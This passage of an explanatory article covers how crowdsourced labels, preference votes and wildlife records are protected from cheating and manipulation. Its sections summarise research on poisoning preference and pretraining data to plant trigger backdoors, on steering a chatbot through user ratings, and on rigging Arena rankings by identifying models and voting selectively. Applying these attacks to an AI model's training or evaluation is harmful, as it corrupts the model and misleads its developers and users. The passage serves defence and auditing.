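Without known answers, the obvious method is to pay contributors when they agree, which rewards laziness. Suppose 5% of comments are toxic, and honest workers label each comment correctly 90% of the time. Two honest workers agree on 82% of comments. A worker who labels everything "not toxic" without reading it agrees with an honest worker on 86%, and earns more. If everyone does this, they always agree and the labels are worthless.

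Later methods subtract the agreement that would happen anyway. They compare two workers' answers to the same question, then compare one worker's answer to that question with the other's answer to a different one:

score = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

Two honest workers would agree on 82% of matched comments and, because most comments are harmless, on 76% of mismatched ones, so their score is 82 − 76 = 6 points. The lazy worker agrees with an honest colleague 86% of the time whether or not the comments match, and so scores zero.

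Zhang, Pang and colleagues (not the team that tested the survey agents) trace the idea to a 2005 paper whose method required organisers to know in advance how people's answers were related. A 2013 method removed that requirement for yes/no questions by having each person answer several. The correlated agreement mechanism of 2016 extended this to questions with more options. It counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same question more often than by chance, so "A is slightly better" and "A is clearly better" might count as agreement.

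This method also fails when workers copy from chatbots. Two people who copy the same model agree far more often on the same question than across different questions, so they can score as well as honest workers or better.

### Removing what a model already knows

Zhang, Pang and colleagues have the organisers put the questions to an LLM themselves. They then sort the questions by the model's answer and measure agreement beyond chance within each group. For answers *a* and *b* from two contributors, and a model answer *k*, they calculate:

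Δ(a, b, k) = P(a, b | k) − P(a | k) P(b | k)

T(a, b, k) is 1 if Δ is positive and 0 if not. To score contributor *i* on question *q*, the software picks a random colleague *j* who answered it, and a second question *q′* that *j* answered and to which the model also gave answer *k*:

score = T(i's answer to q, j's answer to q, k) − T(i's answer to q, j's answer to q′, k)

It averages these scores within each group, then weights each group by how often the model gives that answer.

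In an invented example, the organisers' model picks the first answer in each of 100 comparisons. Two contributors ask the same model, which makes the same choice 90% of the time, with the exceptions falling at random. Two others judge for themselves, and each agrees with the model 70% of the time.

| Pair | Both choose the first answer | They differ | Both choose the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
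| Two copiers | 81 | 18 | 1 |
| Two independent people | 60 | 20 | 20 |

Now add another 100 comparisons in which the model prefers the second answer and the pattern is reversed:

| Pair | Agreement on the same question | Score before accounting for the model | Score after accounting for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copiers | 82% | 82 − 50 = 32 | 82 − 82 = 0 |
| Two independent people | 80% | 80 − 50 = 30 | 80 − 58 = 22 |
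| One of each | 66% | 66 − 50 = 16 | 66 − 66 = 0 |

The copiers agree most often and score highest before the correction. After it, they score zero, because the model's answer explains all their agreement. The independent pair still score 22, because they often reject the model's choice on the same comparisons.

### What has to be true for it to work

Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove two results, the stronger of which covers any form of cheating. This result assumes that once the organisers know their own model's answer, a cheat's copied answer gives them almost no further information about the truth or about other cheats' copied answers. Tests on real data contradicted this assumption. Even answers from two separate runs of the same model were still related after correcting for the organisers' model's answer.

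The weaker result covers naive strategies, in which people judge some questions honestly and copy or guess on the rest, without letting their own opinion affect which they do. It requires only that, after accounting for the model's answers, honest people's answers share more information with each other than copiers' answers share with those of honest people or other copiers. This condition held consistently when the organisers and the copiers used the same model. When they used different models, the copied answers often kept much more of their relationship to human answers.

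Both results also treat questions as interchangeable and contributors as similar to one another. Real crowds are more varied.

### Results on toxicity and preference labels

The first dataset contained 3,459 social media comments, each labelled by five Mechanical Turk workers as hateful, offensive or toxic. The second had 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, each judged on a five-point scale by two ordinary labellers and two experts from Prolific. Zhang, Pang and colleagues replaced some of the labellers with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied an LLM, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% usually gave the most common label.

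They measured how often a randomly chosen original labeller would score higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where guessing gives 50%. These are the averages when the copiers used GPT-4. The worst tenth of trials scored at or below the figures in brackets.

| Labels | Plain agreement | Agreement beyond chance | Dawid-Skene | Also accounting for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 66% (45%) | 84% (75%) | 81% (70%) | 85% (81%) |
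| Offensive | 80% (68%) | 92% (88%) | 89% (82%) | 94% (91%) |
| Toxic | 60% (40%) | 89% (83%) | 85% (79%) | 91% (87%) |
| Preferences | 65% (40%) | 70% (43%) | 68% (41%) | 85% (77%) |

Accounting for the model added only one or two points on the first three tasks, but 15 on preferences. It also avoided the bad trials in which older methods ranked cheats above genuine labellers. Organisers may not need the model's answer to every question. Having it for half of them was usually enough to beat ordinary agreement beyond chance, and sometimes a fifth was enough. Dawid-Skene often did better when there were few or no LLM copiers, or when each copier used a different model.

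The cheats were simulated, and some of the original labellers may have been cheating already. The five LLMs tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date. Even at 85%, a cheat outscores a genuine labeller in about one pair in seven, so a low score, like a detector's flag, is only a reason to investigate further.

### Who gets the wrong score

*People who mix their judgement with a model's.* In the invented example, someone who copies on a random half of the comparisons scores 11 with an independent partner, half the honest score. A careless but honest person could score the same. Zhang, Pang and colleagues regard more complicated mixtures as impractical, but it seems quite natural to decide the easy cases alone and ask a chatbot about the close ones. The weaker proof does not cover this mixture, because the contributor's own opinion determines when they copy.

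If organisers don't know which model people may have used, they can calculate the score with several candidate models and keep the lowest result. This may catch more copiers, but each added model also increases the chance that an honest person gets a low score.

With 20 comparisons each, a copier in the example would outscore an independent person by luck about 13% of the time. With 180 each, roughly the average in the preference dataset, this would almost never happen, but many volunteers never answer that many.

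An honest contributor who picks the same answer as the model in every comparison scores zero, just like someone who copies the model's choices. Developers train models to give answers people like, so this could happen to people with ordinary tastes. People whose tastes nobody else in the project shares also score around zero.

The method can also go wrong on factual questions. If the model is much more accurate than the contributors, any agreement left among them after the correction may be mostly shared mistakes, and the score would reward those mistakes. Zhang, Pang and colleagues therefore recommend the method for tasks where human judgement is the standard.

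### Preferences have no answer key

Zhang, Pang and colleagues conclude that detecting arbitrary cheating may require substantial checking against true answers. A wildlife project can get those answers by sending difficult records to experts, but a preference project can't, because an expert's vote is only one more preference.

Organisers can still get votes they know are human by having some people vote under supervision. They can use those votes to measure how much honest people in that project agree beyond the model's answers, and treat that as the baseline for the scores. In the example, if 30% of a crowd copied the model, the average score across random pairs would fall to about half the baseline, because two people can agree beyond the model's answers only if neither copied it (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The organisers would learn that something was wrong with the batch without accusing anyone.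 The supervised group would need similar tastes to the rest of the crowd, or the organisers would mistake a difference in taste for copying.

A high score does not prove honesty either. Two contributors could secretly agree on a rule, such as always rejecting answers that mention a certain company. Their votes would then match on the same comparisons, and no model's answers would explain the match. If their votes always matched and each contributor agreed with the model 70% of the time, they would score 42 as a pair, almost twice the independent pair's score.

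## Protecting votes, preferences and user feedback from deliberate manipulation

Unlike a careless contributor, whose mistakes can fall anywhere in the data, an attacker chooses which items to falsify and answers the rest honestly. Two contributors who secretly agree to reject answers that mention a certain company would be even harder to catch if they did so only occasionally.

An attacker who votes honestly most of the time can defeat any score that averages over a person's whole record. Suppose someone casts 1,000 votes on Galaxy Zoo and falsifies ten. If the honest votes have an average consistency score of 0.8 and the false ones 0.4, the overall average is 0.796. Galaxy Zoo reduces the weight only of people who score below 0.6, so this person keeps full weight. Known-answer items don't help much either, since an attacker has an incentive to answer them correctly.

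Ten false votes from one account do little harm, but many accounts can target the same ten items. If a comparison has 120 honest votes for answer A and 80 for answer B, 100 accounts voting for B make it win 180 to 120. If each account casts 1,000 votes and only ten are false, 99% of its votes are honest, but together the accounts can reverse ten such results. One person may run all 100 accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack, and AI agents like the one Westwood built make this easier.

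### How little poisoned data it takes

Researchers call the deliberate contamination of training data "poisoning". Many of their experiments create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase or subject, called the trigger. Routine tests of a model seldom include the trigger, so they can miss the backdoor.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an early backdoor attack that used preference data. A trigger phrase made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. *PoisonBench* (Fu et al., 2024) is a standard test for such attacks. The tester alters a small share of preference pairs so that the preferred answer has an unwanted feature, such as a mention of Tesla, and leaves the earlier stage of training clean.

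*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted that design for two small models, with 2.8 and 7 billion parameters. One in ten preference pairs was poisoned to make the models speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned the preference, but it carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new prompts. This may be because direct preference optimization trains a model on the difference between two answers. The model can widen that difference by making the rejected answer less likely, without becoming likely to write the preferred one. One pair in ten is also a lot of data for an outsider to control.

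Attackers who supply whole documents seem to need far less. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

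The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models train on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. Clean text also contains no examples of the trigger followed by normal writing, so it may do little to counteract the poisoning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, they again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data.

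A tolerance set as a percentage therefore gives little protection against an attacker, since 250 documents are only 0.0025% of a collection of ten million. But the figure of 250 doesn't apply directly to votes, because the attacker in this experiment wrote every word of the poisoned documents, while a rater only chooses between answers that someone else has supplied.

In all these laboratory experiments, the researchers put the poisoned data straight into the training set. A real attacker would have to get it past filters and reviewers, and its effect would have to survive the rest of training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They also point out that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that the feasibility of this is less studied than that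 of poisoning text from the web.

### Ratings from a chatbot's users

People who use a chatbot have more control than paid raters, because they write the prompts as well as rate the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues tested what one user could do with only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The user prompted a model so that it sometimes gave an unwanted answer, then used the ratings to reward that answer. After training on those ratings, the model was more likely to give similar answers to prompts that did not ask for them. The researchers used this method to add invented facts, insecure programming habits and fake financial news to the model.

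The researchers ran the training themselves. The attack would work on a commercial chatbot only if its developer trained on individual users' ratings and failed to filter out the attacker's. The attacker's ratings would also have to outweigh everyone else's on the same subject, which is easier if the subject is obscure. Developers publish little about how they use ratings, so outsiders can't tell how often these conditions hold.

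*Constraining Participation* (2024) examined ChatGPT's feedback features and surveyed people who used them. Users could not change their feedback after submitting it. Most feedback was about how well the chatbot performed, and fewer people reported harmful, biased or misleading answers. There may therefore be few honest ratings to counteract an attack on a sensitive subject.

A developer can reduce the risk by using ratings only to find subjects that need attention. Independent raters would then compare new answers on those subjects, without seeing the original user's prompt. This costs more than training on the ratings directly, and it loses some of what honest users were trying to report.

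### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a website where volunteers compare AI models. A user writes a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the public ranking.

A high rank is good publicity for a developer, and people bet on the rankings, so outsiders may also have a reason to rig them. False votes can affect more than the ranking. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) notes that researchers have used data from open voting sites to train reward models, and Arena shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models there.

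Arena gives each model a rating using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. On the scale that Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, the probability that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Arena's software looks for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. With only two models and no ties, the best-fitting gap is:

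R_A − R_B = 400 log₁₀(votes for A / votes for B)

Suppose 1,000 votes split evenly between models A and B, so the rating gap is zero. If someone adds 100 false votes for A, it has 600 votes out of 1,100, a win rate of 54.5%, and the gap becomes 400 log₁₀(600/500), or about 32 points. This result would look convincing, because if the models were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about once in 400 tries. With 10,000 evenly split votes to start, the same 100 false votes would have opened a gap of only 3.4 points.

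The effect of 100 votes is usually harder to predict on the real site than in this example, because a model's votes are spread over many opponents and the ratings all depend on one another. For comparison, Arena has described the difference between ratings of 1069 and 1054 for two submissions of the same model as ordinary statistical noise.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before Arena lists a model. A newly listed model's ranking is easier to shift than that of a model with 50,000 votes.

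### What the vote-rigging studies measured

Model names are hidden during voting, but a model's writing style can reveal its identity. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025), simple software identified a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models tested. The researchers then used about 1.7 million historical votes to simulate an attacker who voted only when the chosen model appeared.

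| Simulated change in rank | False votes | Prompts the attacker had to submit |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth place to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Fifth place to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needed far more prompts than votes because the site picks the models at random. If all 129 models are equally likely to be picked, a given model appears in about one of every 65 pairs.

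Min and colleagues got around this by also using votes between other models. Because all the ratings depend on one another, such a vote can change the chosen model's rank, for example by lowering a rival just above it. In simulations with 20,000 new votes and no defences, attackers who voted only on the chosen model raised it by about four places, while those who used every vote raised it by about ten. The model still rose five or six places when it never appeared in the new votes. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced the gain by only about one place.

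The models in these simulations ranked well below the top, where moving a model one place takes fewer votes. Neither team cast false votes on the live site. When Huang and colleagues published in January 2025, the operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. That is weak reassurance, because successful manipulation would look like ordinary voting.

### Making false votes expensive

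Huang and colleagues write the cost of an attack as:

total cost = (accounts needed × price of an account) + (actions × price of an action) + set-up cost

An action is a prompt or a vote, and the number of accounts an attacker needs is the number of actions divided by the limit per account. Without any defences, one account is enough and each action is nearly free, so the attack costs little more than its set-up, estimated at $440. Defences work by raising the amount an attacker must spend on accounts and actions.

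#### Accounts and rate limits

If a project allows 100 prompts per account, the attacker who needs 206,000 prompts must have 2,060 accounts. At a hypothetical price of $1 per account, that adds $2,060 to the cost of the attack. Requiring an email address, a social media profile or a phone number raises the price. So does requiring accounts to be a month old, although a patient attacker can open them in advance or buy old ones.

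Most people already have an email address, so logging in is little trouble for them. But a login requirement excludes newcomers who have no phone number or don't want to be identified, and Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently when they aren't anonymous. A minimum account age means that newcomers' votes don't count at first, when many people decide whether to come back.

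They suggest basing the rate limit on how much honest users submit, for example the median. But about half of honest users submit more than the median, so many of them would reach the limit. Enthusiastic new users might reach it on their first evening.

#### Charges on each action

A CAPTCHA on every vote makes each fake vote slightly harder to cast, but it also annoys honest people every time they vote and can stop some people with disabilities from voting.

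Projects can also ignore votes on prompts that someone has used before. Huang and colleagues estimated that this would cost their attacker about $2.20 per prompt, or roughly $450,000 for the 206,000 prompts. That estimate is probably far too high, because Min and colleagues' software for identifying models still worked on prompts it had not seen in training. The rule would also discard votes from newcomers who begin with an obvious request, such as asking for a joke.

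#### Random assignment

Randomly assigning comparisons to raters makes it harder for an attacker to choose targets. Suppose a preference dataset has 10,000 comparisons, of which 50 concern a certain company. To cast 100 false votes about that company, an attacker who can choose comparisons has to judge only 100, while one who is assigned them at random has to judge about 20,000.

This works best when the items are independent, but on Arena a vote on one pair of models can affect other models' ranks. Arena also doesn't assign prompts, so users can choose the subject. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) explains that new models may appear more often than others. This gives an attacker more chances to vote on them.

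The drawback for newcomers is that they can't start with what they know. A beginner who recognises only garden birds may get a picture of a wader, and a rater may get a question about tax law. Letting people skip items solves this, but it also lets attackers skip everything except their targets. Organisers can allow skipping and look for people who skip nearly everything outside one subject.

#### Tests for unusual voters

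Organisers can also test whether a person's votes look like other people's. For a series of votes, Huang and colleagues calculate:

T = −2 Σ ln P(vote | ordinary user)

Each user has a score, T, which is high when their votes would be unlikely from an ordinary user. The software simulates many ordinary users and flags any real user whose T falls within the top 1% of the simulated scores. It therefore flags about one honest person in 100, or 1,000 people on a site with 100,000 honest voters. People with minority tastes are much more likely to be wrongly flagged. New accounts with only a few votes are hard to classify, whether they belong to honest newcomers or an attacker.

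The test caught simulated attackers who voted at random when their chosen model wasn't in the pair, but it failed when they followed the public ranking on those pairs. Huang and colleagues then tried publishing slightly inaccurate ratings, so that anyone who voted according to them would stand out. Making the ratings less accurate exposed more attackers but also made the ranking less useful to everyone else.

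Min and colleagues tested similar defences. Suspending people who kept repeating the same choice removed 80% of one attack's gain, but it could also suspend honest newcomers who can't tell two good models apart and keep choosing "tie". Other attacks were harder to stop. When one attacker mixed in some normal votes, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain.

Another defense tested was a filter for votes that contradicted the expected result. It removed any vote against a model whose predicted chance of winning was above 70%. The strongest attacks still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter also deletes the votes of honest people with minority tastes.

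#### Limits on one person's influence

Arena tells users that they can vote as often as they like. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that one session contained 118 votes and that each vote in a session counts separately. Organisers could instead give each person a total weight equal to the square root of their vote count, so that 118 votes would count as about 11.

In the two-model example, 100 false votes from one account would then have a weight of 10. If the 1,000 honest votes came from different people, the gap would be 3.4 points instead of 32. But if the attacker used 100 accounts with one vote each, the gap would be 32 again. How well a limit on influence works therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that accounts belong to different people.

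This limit gives newcomers more influence than before and dedicated volunteers less. In projects like OpenAssistant, where a few people supplied a large share of the data, it could waste much of the honest work. Newcomers can also suffer if organisers count people by internet address, because a whole class of students may share one address.

#### Delay before votes count

Waiting before counting votes gives organisers time to look for patterns that can't be seen in a single vote, such as 40 new accounts that all vote on the same pair in one evening. When Arena introduced a new kind of vote in March 2026, it collected these votes for about two months before counting any of them, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Its staff found that people favoured the answer on the left, and that models gained an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation.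 They corrected both biases before adding the votes to the ratings. Neither bias was an attack, but the delay would also have helped staff deal with one.

A delay deprives newcomers of the pleasure of seeing their vote count. New models also have to wait longer for a reliable rating. Publishing raw votes late does less harm, since only people who audit the ranking have to wait. In a simulation by Min and colleagues with 25 models and anonymous answers, attackers gained an average of five places when they had the full voting history and three when they had only the public ratings.

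### What Arena's operators adopted

Before the rigging studies, Arena had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users. It also discarded votes if an answer revealed a model's name. Huang and colleagues reported in January 2025 that the operators were adding reCAPTCHA and a login. In an older policy page, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena named Sybil attacks as a concern and promised statistical defences and optional logins.

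In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". It said it was targeting users who vote arbitrarily rather than on the quality of the answers. This should remove the votes of people who click at random, but it may miss an attacker, whose votes are deliberate and may be mostly honest.

In January 2026, Arena applied its filters more consistently, including those for revealed names and poor-quality data. The rankings hardly changed, which may mean there was little bad data left to remove or that the filters could not detect it. In March, Arena also restricted voting on generated videos to the person who wrote the prompt. Previously, other members of its Discord community could also vote, so they could choose which videos to judge. Arena presents the restriction as part of a move to its own website, but the restriction also makes targeted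 voting harder.

None of these measures would stop an attacker with enough money. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker could hire many real people to vote.

### What citizen-science projects already have

Citizen-science projects designed most of their checks to find mistakes. Some of these checks also hinder attackers, but they leave gaps.

| Defence | What some projects do | What remains open to an attacker |
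|---|---|---|
| Account history | Pl@ntNet gives newcomers less weight | An attacker can earn weight with correct identifications |
| Rate limits | eBird flags unusually high counts of a bird | The filters limit birds per report, not reports per person |
| Random assignment | Galaxy Zoo and Space Warps choose which pictures a volunteer sees | iNaturalist users choose which records to identify |
| Tests for unusual voters | Galaxy Zoo reduces the weight of people who often disagree with others | A few false votes hardly change a person's average |
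| Limits on influence | iNaturalist's species model uses at most five photos from one observation | One person can submit many observations |
| Delay | eBird hides flagged records until someone reviews them | A record within the normal limits becomes public without review |

Few people would gain from a false bird record, so stricter checks seldom justify losing the beginners they would drive away. Those checks are more worthwhile if the records help decide where someone can build, because somebody may then profit from falsifying a few of them.

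Random assignment is the easiest of these defences for a preference project to copy, because paid raters already expect software to assign their tasks. Wildlife sites can't assign sightings, but they could compare accounts. eBird's filters check records one at a time, so they could not detect the pattern across the birdwatchers Streby and colleagues invented, each of whom reported a single slightly unusual bird.

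## Auditing what got through and repairing the dataset

A false record that gets past the filters, reviewers and scores looks like any other record in the dataset. Organisers can estimate how many false records got through by having competent people recheck a random sample of accepted items. iNaturalist has done this several times since January 2024 and has published its methods and results.

### iNaturalist's accuracy experiments

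For the first experiment, iNaturalist drew 1,000 observations at random and invited validators to check them. To qualify for a species, a validator needed at least three past identifications in which they had been the first to suggest a name that other users later accepted. iNaturalist tried to find five validators for each observation and asked them for the most precise name they were sure of. The observation counted as correct if that name matched the existing one or was more precise, incorrect if it contradicted the existing one, and uncertain if it was vaguer but did not contradict it, such as the genus alone.

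iNaturalist invited 1,232 people, and 887 took part. They checked 96% of the sample, with an average of four validators per observation. According to iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!*, 95% of the Research Grade records were correct, 3% were uncertain and 2% were incorrect. Some or all of the uncertain records may have been right, so the result is better read as a range of 95% to 98%.

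Three more rounds followed by May:

| Round, 2024 | Observations sampled | Where validators had earned their record | Research Grade records correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | Anywhere | 95% |
| February | 1,000 | Same continent | 97% |
| March | 10,000 | Same continent | 95% |
| May | 10,000 | Same country, where possible | 95% |

iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) gives the combined total as 22,000 observations, including 12,464 at Research Grade. An outside check came to a similar figure. Fifty experts examined iNaturalist's plant records from three national parks in Western Australia, and Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* reports that 97% of the Research Grade ones were accurate.

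iNaturalist has continued the series. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, cite a 2025 result in which 1% of Research Grade records were wrong and 8% were uncertain. Counted as in 2024, that would be about 91% correct, even though a smaller share was definitely wrong than in the first round. The percentage can fall simply because validators become more cautious, so anyone comparing rounds needs all three figures.

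### Where the average misleads

Easily recognised species such as mallards and monarch butterflies make up much of iNaturalist's data and raise its average accuracy. In the third round, iNaturalist (2024) estimated that only 81% of Research Grade records of common European fungi were correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 91%.

The samples for rarer groups were too small to estimate accuracy precisely. After two rounds, iNaturalist had checked only five Research Grade records of rarely observed African insects. Three were correct, so the true share of correct records could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. After four rounds, every estimate for rare species was still imprecise.

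One commenter suggested instead making each observation's chance of selection proportional to 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of observations in the same parent group. A sample of 10,000 might then include 5 mallards instead of 25, leaving more room for rare species. Organisers would have to correct for the unequal chances when calculating an overall average, but they would learn more about the groups in which a few bad records do the most damage.

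### What participants objected to

Validators could see the existing names and one another's answers, so a hesitant validator could just agree. iNaturalist replied that a blind test matters for measuring validators' skill, but not for measuring accuracy if the validators are competent, which is what the critics doubted. Validators of the same record disagreed only 1.6% of the time in the first round and 1.2% in the second, but iNaturalist acknowledged that these rates might be too low because validators could see each other's answers. One commenter defended the method, pointing out that museum experts also see earlier labels when they review a specimen.

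Writing for iNaturalist, Loarie (2017) proposed an earlier experiment as a blind test by recruited experts. Comparing its results with those from 2024 would not isolate the effect of blinding, because the observations, years and experts all differed. A better test, which another commenter proposed, would give two groups the same records and hide the existing names from one group.

Some participants thought three successful identifications were too few to qualify someone as a validator. iNaturalist conceded that someone who labelled 1,000 unknown insects "honey bee" might get three right by luck. Identifications of one's own photos also counted toward the three. One validator received a record from a genus they had only identified in their own pictures, by accepting the software's suggestions. When such a validator agrees with the existing name, it might only be because both names came from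 the same software.

Another participant argued that the extra attention made the sampled records more accurate than ordinary ones. This objection seems weaker, because iNaturalist compared the name validators gave each record with the name it had when the sample was drawn. The experiments did improve the records afterwards. In the third round, one validator corrected the name on a salamander record and thought it might be the first record of its species in Mexico.

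### Why a fake photograph can count as correct

In the first round, 13 Research Grade records were incorrect. Eight had the wrong name, and three had a name more precise than the photo could support. The other two combined photos of different organisms. Scaling those two up to the whole site gave an estimate of about 350,000 similar observations, so iNaturalist added a vote for removing them from the pool of usable records.

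The 95% figure is an estimate of how often the name fits the picture, because validators were instructed to name the organism, not to judge the picture's origin. None of the 13 errors concerned whether a photograph was real. A validator who received the altered oriole from Brazil would probably have called it a red-winged blackbird, and the record would have counted as correct.

To audit authenticity, organisers would have to ask contributors for the original files behind a random sample of records. Many contributors would not reply, leaving their records uncertain. iNaturalist had a similar problem early in its first round of accuracy checks. With 68% of the sample checked, it could only say that accuracy was between 60% and 98%.

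The sample should also concentrate on recent uploads. According to the iNaturalist forum thread *Accuracy Experiment*, the 10,000 observations in a 2026 round included some from as early as 2012, long before anyone could generate a convincing wildlife photo. Including old pictures lowers the average share of fakes, which makes it a poor guide to the share among current uploads.

### What 1,400 flags can and cannot show

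Roughly 1,400 of iNaturalist's more than 610 million images have been flagged for AI content, or about 2.3 per million. The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there* also reports that users had marked roughly 600 of them as fully generated. A random sample of 10,000 images would contain 0.02 flagged images on average, so it would almost certainly have none. Auditors would have to examine about 435,000 images to expect to find one.

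One possible explanation is that fakes are rare. Volunteers gain little from inventing a common moth, and someone who wants to cheat can copy a photo from the internet. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, participants compared 422 pages of copyright flags with 12 pages of AI flags, a ratio of about 35 to 1. One participant suspected that some of the AI flags were wrong.

The other explanation is that people do not notice most fakes. The user who made the comparison thought many people did not yet know the AI flag existed, and those who did were mainly catching obvious cases. Copied photos are also easier to trace than newly generated pictures, which have no original for a reverse image search to find. The Next Web reports that researchers had already found several hundred suspect images across iNaturalist, the Macaulay Library and the Brazilian site WikiAves.

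Recognising a fake can depend on knowing what a particular generator produces. In the forum thread *Spam users with AI generated content*, a participant who had recently tested Google's Nano Banana 2 image generator on robber flies described spotting a generated one immediately. They recommended that curators run similar tests on the groups they know, which few identifiers have done.

The flag count alone cannot settle which explanation is right. If every flag is correct, the total depends on the share of AI images that users notice:

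| Share noticed and flagged | AI images in the archive | Share of the archive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,800 | 0.0005% |
| 1% | 140,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 1.4 million | 0.2% |

Both explanations may be partly right, since wholly invented animals may be rare and retouched photographs more common and harder to notice. Even the last row would be a small share overall, but it could exceed the tolerance for a species with few photographs.

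### Estimating from a sample with no fakes

Suppose auditors check 3,000 randomly chosen items and find no fakes. If the true share of fakes is *p* and the auditors recognise every fake they check, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The same limit of 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of items checked, applies to a detector's false-positive rate.

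The limit rises if the auditors miss some fakes. If they recognise a share *s*, it becomes:

upper limit ≈ 3 / (n × s)

For a sample of 3,000 items, the upper limit on the share of fakes is 0.2% if the auditors recognise half of them, and 1% if they recognise one in ten. If the auditors can't recognise fluent fakes at all, a sample of any size gives no upper limit on their share.

Even a perfect audit of all 12,464 Research Grade records in iNaturalist's four rounds could not have put the upper limit on the share of fakes below about 0.024%, roughly 100 times the flagged share. A random audit of this size can rule out heavy contamination, but it cannot confirm that fakes are as rare as the flags suggest.

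### Correcting a detector's count

Organisers can instead run a detector on a sample and correct its count for known errors. If a share *q* of items gets flagged, and the detector has sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, the estimated share of synthetic items is:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate flags 5% of written answers. The estimated share of synthetic answers is (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 3.8%. If the sensitivity is really 40%, perhaps because contributors use a newer model or a humanizer, the estimate should be (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.40 − 0.02), or about 7.9%.

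A larger sample does not correct a wrong assumption about sensitivity. With 1,000 answers, random variation alone would give a range of about 2.1% to 5.6% around the estimate of 3.8%. With 100,000 answers, the range would be much narrower, but if organisers assumed 80% sensitivity, it would still be centred on 3.8% and the true 7.9% would lie far outside it. Organisers should therefore report estimates for several plausible sensitivities.

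The false-positive rate matters just as much when fakes are rare. The best image detector in Yu and colleagues' study caught 60% of AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of real ones. It would flag 1.6% of an archive with no fakes and 1.66% of one in which 0.1% of the images were synthetic. A small error in the assumed false-positive rate would hide that difference. This method suits paid writing tasks much better than wildlife archives.

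### Planting fakes to measure what reviewers miss

Organisers can measure reviewers' catch rate directly by planting fakes. Suppose they add 100 fakes to the normal flow of submissions and the reviewers catch 60. If the reviewers also catch 30 real fakes in the same period, the estimated number present is:

30 / 0.60 = 50

About 20 real fakes therefore got through. With only 100 planted fakes, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. That uncertainty alone means the total number of real fakes, estimated at 50, could be from 43 to 60.

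The calculation assumes that the planted fakes are as hard to catch as the fakes contributors submit. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted fakes but only 30% of the submitted ones, there were really 100 submitted fakes and 70 got through. Organisers should therefore use several generators, include retouched photographs as well as fully generated ones, and imitate the dates, places and picture quality of ordinary submissions. They should calculate a separate catch rate for each kind of fake, because a single average can hide a kind that reviewers almost never notice.

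iNaturalist users have discussed a test of this kind, with staff supervising the accounts. One participant agreed that it would show how large the problem was, but thought it might be hard to coordinate. The test fakes would also have to stay out of research exports and training data. Streby and colleagues' invented bird records stayed in eBird for almost three years, so any such test needs the operators' consent and a fixed date for removing the fakes.

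A preference project can do something similar by paying a few trusted raters to let a chatbot make the choices in some batches. Suppose the project's checks catch 12 of 40 planted batches, or 30%. If the checks also lead to 9 other batches whose raters admit using a chatbot, the project can estimate that there were about 30 such batches in total (9 ÷ 0.3). This estimate will be too low if some raters falsely deny using a chatbot, because investigators can't confirm it from a vote alone.

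### Keeping what a repair will need

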